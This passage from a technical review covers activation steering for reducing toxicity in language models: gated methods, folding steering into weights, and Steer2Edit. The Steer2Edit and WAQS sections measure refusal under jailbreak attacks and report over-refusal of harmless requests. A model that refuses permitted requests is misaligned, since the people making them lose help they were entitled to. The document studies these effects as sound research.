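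| ITI-C | 0.74 / 1.60 | 5.36 / 6.53 | 14.90 / 9.48 | 7.44 / 6.17 | 52.60 / 64.70 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.12 / 1.78 | 5.20 / 6.56 | 14.53 / 9.36 | 6.81 / 5.45 | 51.74 / 64.35 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.95 / 1.87 | 5.37 / 6.55 | 14.75 / 9.35 | 7.24 / 5.56 | 51.63 / 64.55 |
| Mean-AcT, sequential | 0.68 / 1.21 | 3.23 / 5.09 | 14.92 / 9.83 | 6.97 / 5.71 | 51.80 / 64.22 |
| Linear-AcT, sequential | 1.00 / 1.68 | 4.13 / 6.47 | 14.98 / 9.48 | 7.13 / 5.46 | 51.47 / 64.49 |
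| PID-AcT | 0.51 / 0.72 | 2.90 / 4.36 | 15.22 / 9.56 | 7.02 / 6.08 | 51.30 / 64.50 |

PID-AcT had the lowest toxicity on both models. As measured by the classifier, toxicity fell by a factor of 8.2 on Gemma and 8.1 on Llama, which are the paper's headline results. Nguyen and colleagues write that reductions of this size also hold under the LLM judge, but their table shows factors of only 4.6 and 3.4 there. The classifier found the original models toxic in just 4% to 6% of cases, so an eightfold reduction is a drop of four or five percentage points.

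PID-AcT has only a small lead over sequential Mean-AcT. On Gemma, toxicity is 0.51% with PID-AcT and 0.68% with sequential Mean-AcT, with a spread of 0.21 points on each figure. PID-AcT also had the highest Wikipedia perplexity and the lowest MMLU score of any method on that model. Each method is reported at only one setting, so PID-AcT's lead may come from slightly stronger steering. AurA lowered MMLU the least of the effective methods, but removed less toxicity than most.

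### Why steer only some of the time?

All the methods so far apply the same intervention to an encyclopedia article as to abusive text. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, illustrate the problem using bananas as a stand-in for toxic content. They built vectors to steer a model away from bananas, then gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. The opening didn't mention bananas, but under CAA the model continued with a programming question about creating an instance of a class. With a gate, it continued the story of the old man and his many children.

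Their method, DSAS, puts a gate in front of any existing steering method. The gate is a logistic classifier at each layer, which estimates from a token's activation how likely it is to belong to toxic text:

g(h) = sigmoid(θ·h + b)

h′ = (1 − g(h)) × h + g(h) × steered(h)

If g is 0.1, the token gets a tenth of the correction. Training uses 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences, with another 32 non-toxic sentences as the steering target. The classifier learns from sentence averages because there are no toxicity labels for individual tokens, but at run time it scores single tokens. Once an early layer has moved an activation out of the toxic region, later gates detect less toxicity and steer less.

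Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues varied the steering strength and plotted toxicity against Wikipedia perplexity and MMLU. At equal toxicity, the gated versions had lower perplexity and higher MMLU scores than the ungated ones. They also fixed a budget, allowing perplexity to rise by at most 5% and MMLU to fall by at most 3%, and looked for the lowest toxicity within it. The prompts came from a dataset designed to provoke toxic responses. Each cell shows toxicity in per cent without and with DSAS:

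| Steering method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 13.67 / 8.64 | 4.51 / 3.48 | 14.19 / 9.79 |
| ITI | 16.50 / 11.79 | 6.97 / 3.17 | 18.76 / 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 / 3.98 | 6.50 / 2.26 | 15.57 / 12.80 |

Without steering, the three models scored 25.50%, 18.53% and 29.39%. The DSAS gate helped in all nine cases. With CAA on Gemma, it also lowered perplexity from 15.52 to 14.78, about the original model's level. CAST, a rival gate that only switches steering on or off depending on whether an activation passes a similarity threshold, reached 11.13% on Qwen 2.5 7B, better than DSAS with ITI or LinEAS.

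The perplexity figures come from Wikipedia sentences, which are an easy test for a gate, so the figures are weak evidence of how the model writes when the gate is open.

### Choosing coordinates and choosing tokens

When the DSAS gate opens, it applies the whole vector, including coordinates that have nothing to do with toxicity or already have a harmless value. *GAPS* adds two tests for each coordinate of the activation. One runs in advance and keeps only coordinates that reliably separate toxic from non-toxic examples. It uses the same AUROC score as AurA and asks whether it differs from 0.5 by more than seven times the standard deviation expected by chance:

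|AUROC − 0.5| > 7 × √((N₁ + N₂ + 1) / (12N₁N₂))

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of toxic and non-toxic examples. With 700 of each, a coordinate passes if its score is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

The other test runs at every token. It models a coordinate's values on toxic text as one bell curve and its values on non-toxic text as another, and steers the coordinate only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve. For example, if the toxic curve is centred on 2, the non-toxic curve is centred on 0, and both are equally wide, the test steers the coordinate only when its value is above 1.

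Under the same 5% and 3% limits as in the DSAS experiment (with MMLU scored by the probability of the correct option), toxicity on Gemma-3 4B fell from 6.52% to 3.52% with DSAS alone, and to 0.48% with both GAPS tests added. Perplexity was 16.54, against 16.06 for the unsteered model. On Qwen-3 1.7B, toxicity was 4.06% with DSAS, 2.32% with the combination, and 1.86% with the run-time test on its own, so most of the benefit comes from checking the current value of a coordinate. At equal toxicity, ungated steering had higher perplexity than DSAS or CAST on both models, and adding GAPS gave equal or lower perplexity again. On MMLU, the advantage was clear only for Gemma. On Qwen, all the methods, including ungated steering, performed about equally over most of the range.

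A gate can also take account of what the model has written so far. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fix the share of tokens that steering may touch and ask which ones to choose. Their simpler gate, CFP, steers the tokens whose activations lie furthest towards toxicity. The other, CLABS, remembers recent tokens. It computes an alignment score s(t) for each token, higher when the activation is further from toxicity, and then

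e(t) = target − s(t)

E(t) = (1 − β)E(t−1) + βe(t)

p(t) = p₀ + ae(t) + bE(t), limited to the range from 0 to 1

and steers the token with probability p(t). The running average E grows if the text stays toxic for several tokens, so a sustained drift attracts more steering than a single bad word. With β = 0.2, the setting in the experiments, the memory covers roughly the last five tokens. PID-AcT also accumulates errors, but across layers and before deployment, whereas CLABS does so across tokens while the model writes.

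Eshraghi and colleagues tested the toxicity vector on Gemma 2 2B by measuring the perplexity of its responses to ordinary instructions, a harder test than Wikipedia. Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 with every token steered. With half the tokens steered, it was 23.9 using CLABS to choose them, 24.5 using CFP and 30.2 choosing at random. Two LLM judges preferred the CLABS and CFP responses to the unsteered ones slightly more often than not, and the fully steered responses less often.

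On toxic prompts, CLABS and CFP also lowered toxicity more than other gates that steered the same share of tokens, particularly when that share was small. The comparison with full steering is less fair because all methods used the same strength, and a weaker vector applied to every token might have done less damage than the 41.2 measured at that strength. The DSAS and GAPS experiments avoid this problem by also varying the strength of the ungated baseline.

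### Steering to a fixed point

Another way to protect harmless text is to set a destination instead of a distance. Steer-to-Target-Projection, from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, measures how far an activation lies along a unit vector v that points towards the desired behaviour. If this projection, ρ, falls below a classifier's decision boundary, the method moves it to a target value s:

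h′ = h + (s − ρ)v if ρ is below the boundary; otherwise h′ = h

If the boundary is 2 and the target is 3, projections of 1 and −4 both become 3, and a projection of 2.5 does not change. Steering therefore moves a badly misaligned token further than a borderline one, and it never pushes a token past the target.

Herbster and colleagues tested this on honesty and compassion rather than toxicity. They gave Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest, or dismissive towards people in distress, then tried to restore the lost trait. Of the two behaviours, dismissiveness is closer to toxic language. On Llama, Steer-to-Target-Projection and two other methods, including ordinary constant steering, raised compassion to between 71 and 78 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 95. The coherence scores are high partly because Herbster and colleagues only considered settings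 that kept at least 90% of the coherence of the properly prompted model.

Over ten turns with a distressed user, responses became less coherent under constant steering but stayed coherent under Steer-to-Target-Projection, and were also less repetitive. In the honesty experiments on Llama, however, Steer-to-Target-Projection lowered scores on general benchmarks. Activations for neutral questions fell near or below the boundary, so the test classified harmless text as misaligned and the method steered it. A toxicity gate with a badly placed boundary would presumably fail in the same way.

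### What run-time control makes possible

ToxEdit combines editing with gated steering. At run time, a detector uses the model's activations to route requests through either edited or ordinary pathways. A request that looks harmless can therefore take the ordinary pathway, which a permanent weight edit does not allow. However, the software has to run the detector as well as load the weights.

In principle, steering also lets an operator choose the strength for each request. A service for children could use a high α, while a moderator who needs the model to quote abusive messages could set it to zero, with both using the same checkpoint. The experiments above vary α between test runs rather than between users, so they don't test this benefit. The operator also loses this choice if the developer folds the vector into the weights, which is possible for some of these methods.

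Finally, steering can be limited to generated tokens. Herbster and colleagues include this as an option, and CLABS makes its decisions as each new token appears. If a user pastes in a hostile email and asks for a summary, the model can then process the email with its original activations and be steered only while it writes the summary. A weight edit affects how the model processes both. The drawback of steering only generated tokens is that the attention blocks still use the prompt's unsteered activations, so some of the prompt's toxicity can carry over into the response.

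## Which steering interventions can be folded exactly into the weights?

Folding a steering intervention means storing it in the checkpoint, so that the model computes the steered activations without an extra step at inference time. The folding is exact if the edited model and the steered model give the same activations for every text, apart from rounding. An exactly folded intervention is a permanent weight edit that removes as much toxicity as the original steering.

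A matrix W in the model turns an input z into

h = Wz + b

where b is the bias, a stored vector that the model adds whatever the input is. Some matrices have no bias. Now suppose that steering is an affine step, one that multiplies h by a fixed matrix M and adds a fixed vector c. Then

Mh + c = M(Wz + b) + c = (MW)z + (Mb + c)

Applying an affine steering step, which maps y to My + c, to the output Wz + b gives (MW)z + (Mb + c), so a developer can store MW in place of W and Mb + c in place of b. An affine step on the input of a matrix can also be folded in, since W(Mz + c) + b = (WM)z + (Wc + b). If M or c has to change with the text, no fixed weights and bias can replace the steering step.

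### A constant shift becomes a bias

CAA adds the same vector αr, which points away from toxicity, to every activation, so M is the identity matrix and only the bias changes:

b′ = b + αr

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) adds a CAA-type vector αr to the output of a whole layer (an attention block followed by an MLP block), which is the residual stream just after the MLP has added its result. A bias of αr on that layer's MLP down-projection therefore adds the same vector at the same point.

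For example, let the toxicity direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and let the down-projection W have rows (2, 1) and (1, 3) and no bias. The MLP coefficients z = (1, 0) give an output of (2, 1), whose component along d is 2. Steering by −d changes the output to (1.4, 0.2) and lowers that component to 1. Storing (−0.6, −0.8) as the down-projection's bias has the same effect for every z.

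PID-AcT folds in the same way, with one bias per layer, because its vectors stay fixed once the model is in use. DeStein adds its vectors to the attention heads, just before the output projection W_O. If DeStein steers every token, folding it in changes the output projection's bias from b to b + W_O s, where s is the list of all these additions in one layer.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It tests whether steering stored in the weights survives further training, and states that ActAdd "cannot be absorbed into weights". *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes ActAdd as biasing the model's computation, which suggests the opposite. Glass and colleagues are right about weight matrices. Any matrix turns a zero input into a zero output, so no W′ can satisfy W′z = Wz + αr at z = 0 unless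 αr is zero. But a layer with a bias can produce a nonzero output from a zero input.

But many open-weight models, including Llama-type models, lack the down-projection biases that GPT-2 has. To fold CAA into Llama 3, a developer has to add a bias to the architecture and make sure that the serving software loads it. Software written for the standard layout might reject the extra parameter, or ignore it and run the model unsteered. Steering at the token embedding needs no bias, because each token selects exactly one embedding vector, so adding αr to all of them shifts every position. But this only works before the first layer, and CAA usually steers a middle one.

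The LessWrong post *implementing activation steering* instead changes the bias of the matrix that reads the activation, from b to b + Wr, and leaves the matrix that writes it alone. The post warns that this generally doesn't work for the residual stream, which many later blocks read, each after a normalisation step. The warning doesn't apply to a bias on the writing matrix, which adds the vector once, before any of those blocks read the stream.

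### Scaling neurons and coordinates

AurA, which damps neurons that respond to toxic text, can be folded into the weights without adding parameters. *Whispering Experts* (Suau, Delobelle and colleagues, 2024) gives the folded form, which multiplies a neuron's row of W and its entry in b by the neuron's damping factor. With a factor of 0.5, a row of (2, −4) and a bias of 1 become (1, −2) and 0.5, and the neuron's value for the input (3, 1) falls from 3 to 1.5. If the model has no bias, only the row of W changes.

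This damping acts before the MLP's nonlinear activation function, so halving a neuron's value there generally has a different effect from halving it afterwards. Damping after the function can also be folded exactly into the weights, but by scaling the neuron's vector in the down-projection.

Suau and colleagues selected the neurons using 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. On RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity score of Mistral 7B fell from 0.380 to 0.173, while its Wikipedia perplexity rose from 6.24 to 6.96. Toxicity fell from 0.395 to 0.243 for Falcon 40B and from 0.382 to 0.289 for GPT2-XL. These results also apply to the permanent edit. A cruder edit, which sets selected neurons to zero, did better on Mistral, with a toxicity of 0.103 and a perplexity of 6.78. However, it depends on choosing the right number of neurons, and silencing too many severely damaged the models.

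Linear-AcT scales and shifts each coordinate, so it is affine too. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) notes that it can be merged into the model's linear layers, after which it adds no computation. The map is still affine at partial strength, so it can still be merged. In the earlier example, the full map h′ = 0.5h − 1 becomes h′ = 0.75h − 0.5 at half strength.

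The version used by default against toxicity, however, changes a coordinate only if its value lies within the range observed on toxic training texts, because the map is less reliable outside that range. The toxic values in the example ran from 2 to 6, so a value of 6 moves to 2, but a value of 8 stays at 8, whereas the unrestricted affine map would move it to 3. This range check is a gate, so the default version can't be folded exactly into the weights. The default version reduced toxic outputs from 4.17% to 0.56% on Gemma 2 2B and from 5.80% to 1.35% on Llama 3 8B. A developer who folds the unrestricted map would have to test it separately.

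Rodríguez and colleagues also list older steering methods as linear maps of this kind, but not every method with that form can be folded into the weights. RePE, one of the methods they list, computes its vector from the current prompt, so there is no fixed vector to store in the weights.

### Projection at every layer becomes orthogonalisation

Projection removes whatever an activation contains along the toxicity direction d:

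h′ = h − d(dᵀh)

Here dᵀh is a single number, the amount of toxicity in h, and d has length 1. Applied to the output of one writing matrix, the step folds into

W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

With the matrix from the example, dᵀW = (2, 3). These are the amounts that the two columns of W write along d. Subtracting 2d from the first column and 3d from the second gives

W′ = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.6, 0.6]]

For z = (1, 0), the original output is (2, 1). Steering subtracts 2d = (1.2, 1.6) from it, leaving (0.8, −0.6). The edited matrix produces the same vector directly from z.

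The residual stream is a sum of many such outputs, so the equivalence needs one more step, which *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* proves for the refusal direction. The same algebra holds for a toxicity direction. Suppose the stream x has no component along d just before a block adds Wz. Projecting the new stream then gives

(x + Wz) − d dᵀ(x + Wz) = x + Wz − d(dᵀW)z = x + W′z

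The new stream has no component along d either, so the same argument applies to every later block. The stream must also start with no component along d, so the token embedding needs the edit. Any positional embedding and output biases need it too. If a developer skips the token embedding, each token adds its original component along d to the stream, and the later edits don't remove it.

Orthogonalisation needs no new parameters, so it suits Llama-type models better than a constant shift does. It isn't exact in every architecture, however. Gemma 2 normalises each block's output and multiplies each coordinate by its own gain before adding the result to the stream. With gains of 1 and 2, an output orthogonal to d, such as (0.8, −0.6), becomes proportional to (0.8, −1.2), which has a component along d again. A folded constant shift would also have to be added after this normalisation.

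ProFS edits only some of the matrices that write to the residual stream. This edit is exactly equivalent to projecting the outputs of the edited MLP blocks before adding them to the stream.

Glass and colleagues also use a partial edit, W′ = W − a·d(dᵀW), with a between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to steering that shrinks the component along d once in each block's output, but not to steering that shrinks it in the whole stream after every block, which reduces earlier blocks' contributions again each time. Suppose two blocks each write one unit of toxicity and a is 0.5. The edited weights leave 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 unit in the stream. Steering the stream leaves 0.5 after the first block and (0.5 + 1) × 0.5 = 0.75 after the second. The two methods agree only when a is 1, which removes the component completely.

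### Why projection at a single layer does not fold

Some methods project the stream at only one layer. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) does this for social bias rather than toxicity, using a hook (a function that runs whenever the layer finishes) to remove a bias direction from the penultimate layer's output. A single projection is harder to fold into the weights than a projection at every layer.

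The residual stream at the chosen layer already contains contributions from the embedding and all earlier blocks. Suppose the embedding adds 1 unit of toxicity, the first layer 2 and the second 0.5. Projection after the second layer removes all 3.5 units, while orthogonalising only the second layer's writing matrices removes 0.5 and leaves 3. Orthogonalising the earlier matrices too would remove the rest, but the first and second layers would then receive a stream without its toxic component and might compute different outputs in every other coordinate as well, whereas single-layer steering leaves those computations unchanged.

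The other possibility is to edit the matrices that read the stream after the chosen layer. In most current models, a normalisation step first divides the stream by a measure of its length, and projection changes that length. The activation (2, 1) has length √5, or about 2.24, and its projection (0.8, −0.6) has length 1. If steering comes first, the normalisation divides by 1. If the projection is folded into the next matrix, the normalisation has already divided by 2.24, so the result is too small by that factor. For the activation (1, 3), the factor is √10, or about 3.16. No fixed matrix can correct the factor because it varies with the text.

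Even without normalisation, the stream continues past those matrices to all later layers, which may add new toxicity to it. Single-layer steering removes the toxic component already in the stream and keeps whatever later layers add, but a later matrix receives only the sum of the two and can't separate them.

### Which concept scores give a foldable intervention?

Steering doesn't have to move every activation by the same amount in order to fold. Zhu and Khalili (2026), in *WAQS*, start from a concept score f(x), a function that is higher the more of a concept an activation x contains. Steering then follows the gradient of f, the direction in which the score rises fastest:

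x′ = x + α∇f(x)

For toxicity, α would be negative, so that the score falls. If f is linear, as with an ordinary probe, the gradient is a constant and the result is a constant shift. Zhu and Khalili use a quadratic score instead:

f(x) = xᵀAx + wᵀx + k, with A symmetric

∇f(x) = 2Ax + w

x′ = (I + 2αA)x + αw

The size and direction of the steering now depend on the activation, but the step is still an affine function of it, so the general rule for folding it into the weights still applies. For example, with a single coordinate x, a score of x² + x has gradient 2x + 1, so steering with α = −0.1 gives x′ = x − 0.1(2x + 1) = 0.8x − 0.1. This lowers a value of 1 by 0.3 and a value of 5 by 1.1.

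Zhu and Khalili prove that the steering step x + α∇f(x), with α nonzero, can be affine only if the score f is at most quadratic. If the step is affine, subtracting x and dividing by α shows that ∇f is affine too. The second derivatives of f are then constant, so f, being smooth, is a polynomial of degree at most two. Conversely, the formula above shows that any such polynomial gives an affine step. A cubic score such as f = x³ gives x + 3αx², and no fixed multiplication and addition can reproduce the squared term.

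The proof covers only interventions that follow the gradient of one smooth score. Projection is one of these, with f = −½(dᵀx)² and α = 1. A fixed rotation of the activations doesn't follow the gradient of any score, but it can also be folded into the weights because it multiplies the activations by a fixed matrix.

If the two kinds of text follow bell curves with different averages, the best score is linear when their spreads are equal and quadratic when their spreads differ. Rodríguez and colleagues found different spreads for toxic and non-toxic sentences in Gemma 2 2B, so Zhu and Khalili's method might help with toxicity, but their experiments cover truthfulness, refusal, sycophancy and corrigibility (accepting correction).

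For truthfulness, Zhu and Khalili steered one attention head of Llama 2 7B and asked the model questions based on common misconceptions. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The third column below is accuracy on a multiple-choice version, which they also used to choose the steering strength. Cross-entropy measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The "frozen" row uses the quadratic probe's average direction as a constant.

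| Steering on Llama 2 7B | True answers (%) | True × informative (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe | 41.62 | 20.43 | 35.37 | 2.41 |
| Quadratic probe, frozen | 38.63 | 13.47 | 33.66 | – |
| Linear probe | 38.07 | 13.28 | 33.78 | 2.13 |
| Difference in means | 39.53 | 18.82 | 33.78 | 2.17 |

The frozen version did no better than the constant methods, so the gain seems to come from adapting to each activation. However, the lead in multiple choice is within the spread between runs. Zhu and Khalili describe the cross-entropy values as comparable, but 2.41 corresponds to a perplexity of about 11.1 and 2.13 to about 8.4, so the quadratic probe may simply have steered more strongly.

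The quadratic probe and a difference in means gave similar refusal results on Llama 2 7B. Under three jailbreak attacks, the success rates were 9%, 4.0% and 1.0% with the quadratic probe, and 10%, 7.8% and 1.0% with a difference in means. Zhu and Khalili write that the quadratic probe had the lowest rate on all three attacks, but their table lists 0% for spherical steering on the first. The quadratic probe had a larger advantage on sycophancy. Steering against it lowered the model's preference for the sycophantic answer by 0.078 with the quadratic probe, 0.040 with CAA and 0.036 with a linear probe.

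Two problems limit when the method can be folded into the weights. The term αw still needs a bias, which Llama 2 lacks. Zhu and Khalili also acknowledge that the method generally can't be folded if it acts on the residual stream, because each block's input also reaches the next block without passing through a matrix. When they compared seven positions for truthfulness, steering the residual stream before an attention block gave the best multiple-choice score, 30.0%. Steering either the attention output or the MLP output, where folding is exact, gave 26.7%.

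Folding saves little time. In Zhu and Khalili's test on Llama 3.1 8B, the original and folded models both generated 2,636.7 tokens per second, while adding a constant vector at run time reduced this by 0.3%, to 2,629.1. Wu (2025) calculates in *On representation steering* that adding one vector increases the arithmetic in a typical 7-billion-parameter model by only about 0.0002%. A stronger reason to fold is that the resulting file can run without steering code.

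### Why a gate has to stay at run time

An affine step must send the midpoint of two activations to the midpoint of their results. Gated steering generally breaks this rule. In the earlier example of Steer-to-Target-Projection, the boundary was 2 and the target was 3, so a projection of 1 moves to 3 and one of 5 stays at 5. Their midpoint is 3, which an affine step would send to 4, but the method leaves it at 3.

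The same goes for CAST and GAPS, which switch steering on or off at a threshold. DSAS has no threshold, but it multiplies the correction by a sigmoid, a nonlinear function of the activation. CLABS is even further from a fixed matrix because its decision depends on earlier tokens and partly on chance. A developer can fold the vector that any of these methods adds into the weights, but the model would then apply it to harmless text as well.

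### Prompt tokens and rounding

Folding a steering vector into a bias is exact only if the steering covers every position, as activation addition does in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Run-time steering can skip the prompt, but a folded shift also changes activations for the user's text, any system prompt and the markers that separate turns. Later attention blocks use those shifted activations, so the two methods can give different answers from the first word. One comment under *implementing activation steering* includes code that adds the vector only to the first two tokens, which a bias can't reproduce.

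Rounding causes smaller differences. Models usually store their weights with 16 bits per number. In bfloat16, a common format, the next number after 1.5 is about 1.508, so adding 0.002 to a weight of 1.5 has no effect once the file is saved. Run-time steering rounds the activations instead, so the two versions can differ slightly. If two next tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the texts diverge from there.

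Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, rounds much more coarsely. Suppose it rounds the orthogonalised matrix from the example to multiples of 0.5. The first column changes from (0.8, −0.6) to (1, −0.5), and its component along d rises from 0 to 0.2. The original column had a component of 2, so the edit still removes most of the toxicity, but the matrix again adds a little to its output. Projecting that output at run time would still remove the remaining component.

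Zhu and Khalili write that their folded checkpoints work with existing quantisation pipelines, but this doesn't guarantee that quantisation preserves the steering. Glass and colleagues suggest that quantisation could damage a folded edit at least as much as fine-tuning does, but they did not test this. For an orthogonalised model, a developer can check whether the edit survived by computing dᵀW for every writing matrix from the quantised weights. Each result should be close to zero.

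## What is gained by turning a steering vector into a selective weight edit?

Exact folding reproduces steering, including its side effects. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the steering vector to choose which weights to edit, and never adds it to an activation. The method compares the vector with what each small part of the model writes to the residual stream, finds the parts that write most consistently along or against it, and changes only those parts' weights, each part by its own amount.

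These components are individual attention heads and MLP neurons, each with its own writing matrix W. For a head, W is the slice of the attention output projection that multiplies that head's output. For a neuron, it is one column of the down-projection. The steering vector v is a difference in means, computed separately for the attention block and the MLP block at every layer. It points towards the behaviour the developer wants, so for detoxification it would point away from toxicity.

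### From a vector to a weight change

Each selected component gets a rank-one edit, the product of one output direction u and one input direction k, scaled by a number λ:

W′ = W + λukᵀ

For an input h, the component's output changes by λ(k·h)u. The vector u sets the direction of the change, k determines which inputs trigger it, and λ sets its strength.

Sun and colleagues derive u from the requirement that the edit change outputs only along v. For any direction z perpendicular to v, the edit's effect along z is λ(z·u)(k·h), which must therefore be zero. Since k·h is nonzero for some inputs, z·u must be zero. This holds for every such z, so u must lie along v. The method uses the unit vector v̂ = v/‖v‖.

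The component already writes an amount s(h) = vᵀWh along v, which varies with the input. The edit should be strongest on the inputs where s(h) is large, so Sun and colleagues choose the k that maximises the correlation between s(h) and the edit's effect along v. Since s(h) is the dot product of h with Wᵀv, and the edit's effect is proportional to the dot product of h with k, the correlation is perfect when k points along Wᵀv. Scaling to unit length gives k = Wᵀv/‖Wᵀv‖.

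Putting u and k into the formula gives

W′ = W + (λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖) v̂(v̂ᵀW)

This edit has the same form as partial orthogonalisation, except that the fraction differs for each component and can be positive or negative. It multiplies what each component writes along v by 1 + λ/‖Wᵀv̂‖. For example, if v̂ᵀW is (2, 3), which has length 3.6, the component writes 28% less along v with λ = −1 and nearly twice as much with λ = 3.5. Like orthogonalisation, the edit needs no bias. Because it scales output in both directions, a strengthened head that writes against v on some input now does so more strongly.

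To set λ, Sun and colleagues first give each component an importance score,

g = cos(v, Wμ)

where μ is the component's average input, so Wμ is its output for that input. A score near 1 means that this output points along v, and a score near −1 means that it points the other way. The cosine ignores the size of the output, which varies greatly between layers. The method then chooses all the λ values together, by maximising

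Σ gλ − ρ[γ Σ|λ| + ½(1 − γ) Σλ²]

The first term rewards edits that agree with the scores. The second charges for them: the absolute values push weak edits to exactly zero, and the squares hold down the large ones. The number ρ is the overall price of editing, with separate values for heads and neurons, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of the two charges. The solution for each component is a soft threshold:

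λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ργ, 0) / (ρ(1 − γ))

With ρ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8, the threshold ργ is 0.16 and the divisor is 0.04. Three invented scores then give:

| Importance score g | Calculation | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | (0.30 − 0.16) / 0.04 | 3.5 |
| −0.20 | −(0.20 − 0.16) / 0.04 | −1 |
| 0.10 | below the threshold | 0 |

The third component keeps its original weights. The first component's score is only 1.5 times the second's, but its edit is 3.5 times as strong.

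### Steer2Edit against ordinary steering

Sun and colleagues tested refusal, truthfulness and reasoning length, but not toxic wording. For refusal, they sent Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B harmful requests disguised by two jailbreak attacks, GCG and the stronger ADV-LLM. They measured utility as average accuracy on school mathematics, programming and common-sense questions. For truthfulness, they checked whether Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B assigned a higher probability to a true answer than to a plausible false one. For reasoning length, they counted the tokens that Qwen3 4B Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron 7B wrote while solving problems.

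Sun and colleagues compared Steer2Edit with three steering methods. RepEngineering, in the version they used, adds a fixed vector to the output of every block. CAA adds one vector a third of the way up the model, and ODESteer works at the same layer but adapts its correction to the activation. At matched utility, they report that Steer2Edit improved on the strongest of these methods by an average of 17.2% in safety, 9.8% in truthfulness and 12.2% in reasoning length. Only CAA on Mistral 7B reached about the same trade-off between refusal and utility as Steer2Edit, and it did much worse on the other two behaviours.

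The clearest comparison is on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that also accepts images, because both methods lowered its utility equally, from 76.6% to 76.0%. Under attack, it refused 98.2% of harmful requests after the edit and 85.4% with steering. The edit reduced capability more on Llama 2 70B, where it raised refusals from 66.6% to 97.0% but lowered utility from 51.8% to 35.7% and the mathematics score from 48.3% to 26.9%. Steering at moderate strength raised refusals only to 78.9% but kept utility at 48.1%.

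A model can also score well under attack by refusing almost everything. To check for this, Sun and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B Chat on about 1,000 harmless requests that look risky. The original model already refused 60.1% of them. Steer2Edit raised this to 66.4% and raised refusals under attack from 49.9% to 88.1%. Steering at a strength that refused almost the same share of harmless requests, 65.8%, refused only 60.5% under attack. This result matters because the refusal vector came from contrasting refusals of harmful requests with helpful answers to benign ones, and in earlier work on refusal, a similar contrast mostly captured the harmfulness of the request.

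### Is the gain due to the weights or to the selection?

Steer2Edit differs from the three baselines both in targeting chosen components and in editing their weights. Two further baselines, ITI and AUSteer, also choose components but steer them at run time. ITI shifts selected attention heads, and AUSteer rescales selected units inside the attention or MLP blocks. The table also includes AlphaEdit, a weight edit designed for changing facts, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands.

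| Method on Llama 2 7B Chat | Refusals under attack (%) | Utility (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| ITI, compromise setting | 70.5 | 27.2 |
| AUSteer, compromise setting | 77.2 | 30.2 |
| AUSteer, highest refusal | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |

Steer2Edit clearly beats ITI here. The comparison with AUSteer is less decisive, because AUSteer's compromise setting has a refusal rate 11 points lower than Steer2Edit's but utility two points higher. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that each method picks its own components, so the experiment can't separate the effect of selecting components from the effect of editing weights.

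A program could get the same result at run time by scaling each chosen component's output along v by the same factor. The improvement in the trade-off must therefore come from which components the method changes and from scaling their outputs instead of adding a constant, not from storing the change in the weights.

AlphaEdit's failure is weak evidence about weight edits in general. Sun and colleagues applied it to one MLP layer, with a constraint that protects the model's behaviour on benign prompts, while Steer2Edit could change heads and neurons in every layer. They did not compare Steer2Edit with ProFS, Model Surgery or DINM.

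### How far does the search for settings favour the method?

Steer2Edit requires tuning two values of ρ and one of γ. Sun and colleagues began with five candidates for each, or 125 combinations, and discarded those that produced repetition or nonsense on 20 short prompts. They then searched a finer grid for each model and behaviour (another 125 combinations for Llama 2 7B) and ranked the results by the target behaviour on held-out data. For the three main baselines, they varied the strength to trace trade-off curves, and kept CAA and ODESteer at one fixed layer. They tried 16 combinations for ITI and 32 for AUSteer.

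The search used validation data separate from the test data, but its 250 attempts gave it more chances to find a good compromise than a method that varies a single setting. A layer a third of the way up may also be a poor place for CAA. The 17.2% is therefore probably somewhat generous. The comparison would be fairer if the baselines could also search over layers, with the same number of attempts.

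One result suggests the settings are not very fragile. Sun and colleagues relabelled the truthfulness examples using a different language model as judge, then recomputed the vectors and kept the old settings. On Llama 3 8B, the new edit scored 50.6% accuracy on the truthfulness test, compared with 53.1% for the first edit and 40.3% for the original model. Its utility was 66.3%, higher than the first edit's 62.7%.

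The edit's effect depends heavily on the details of the formula. When Sun and colleagues left out the normalisation in g, layers with large outputs dominated the edit, and Qwen3 4B wrote an average of 21 tokens per problem and solved only 0.13% of the problems. This edit would rank first if judged only by brevity. Removing the penalty on absolute values, so that every component gets some edit, destroyed Llama 3 8B's utility. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the same dense edit slightly outperformed the full method on both truthfulness and utility, so sparse edits are not always better.

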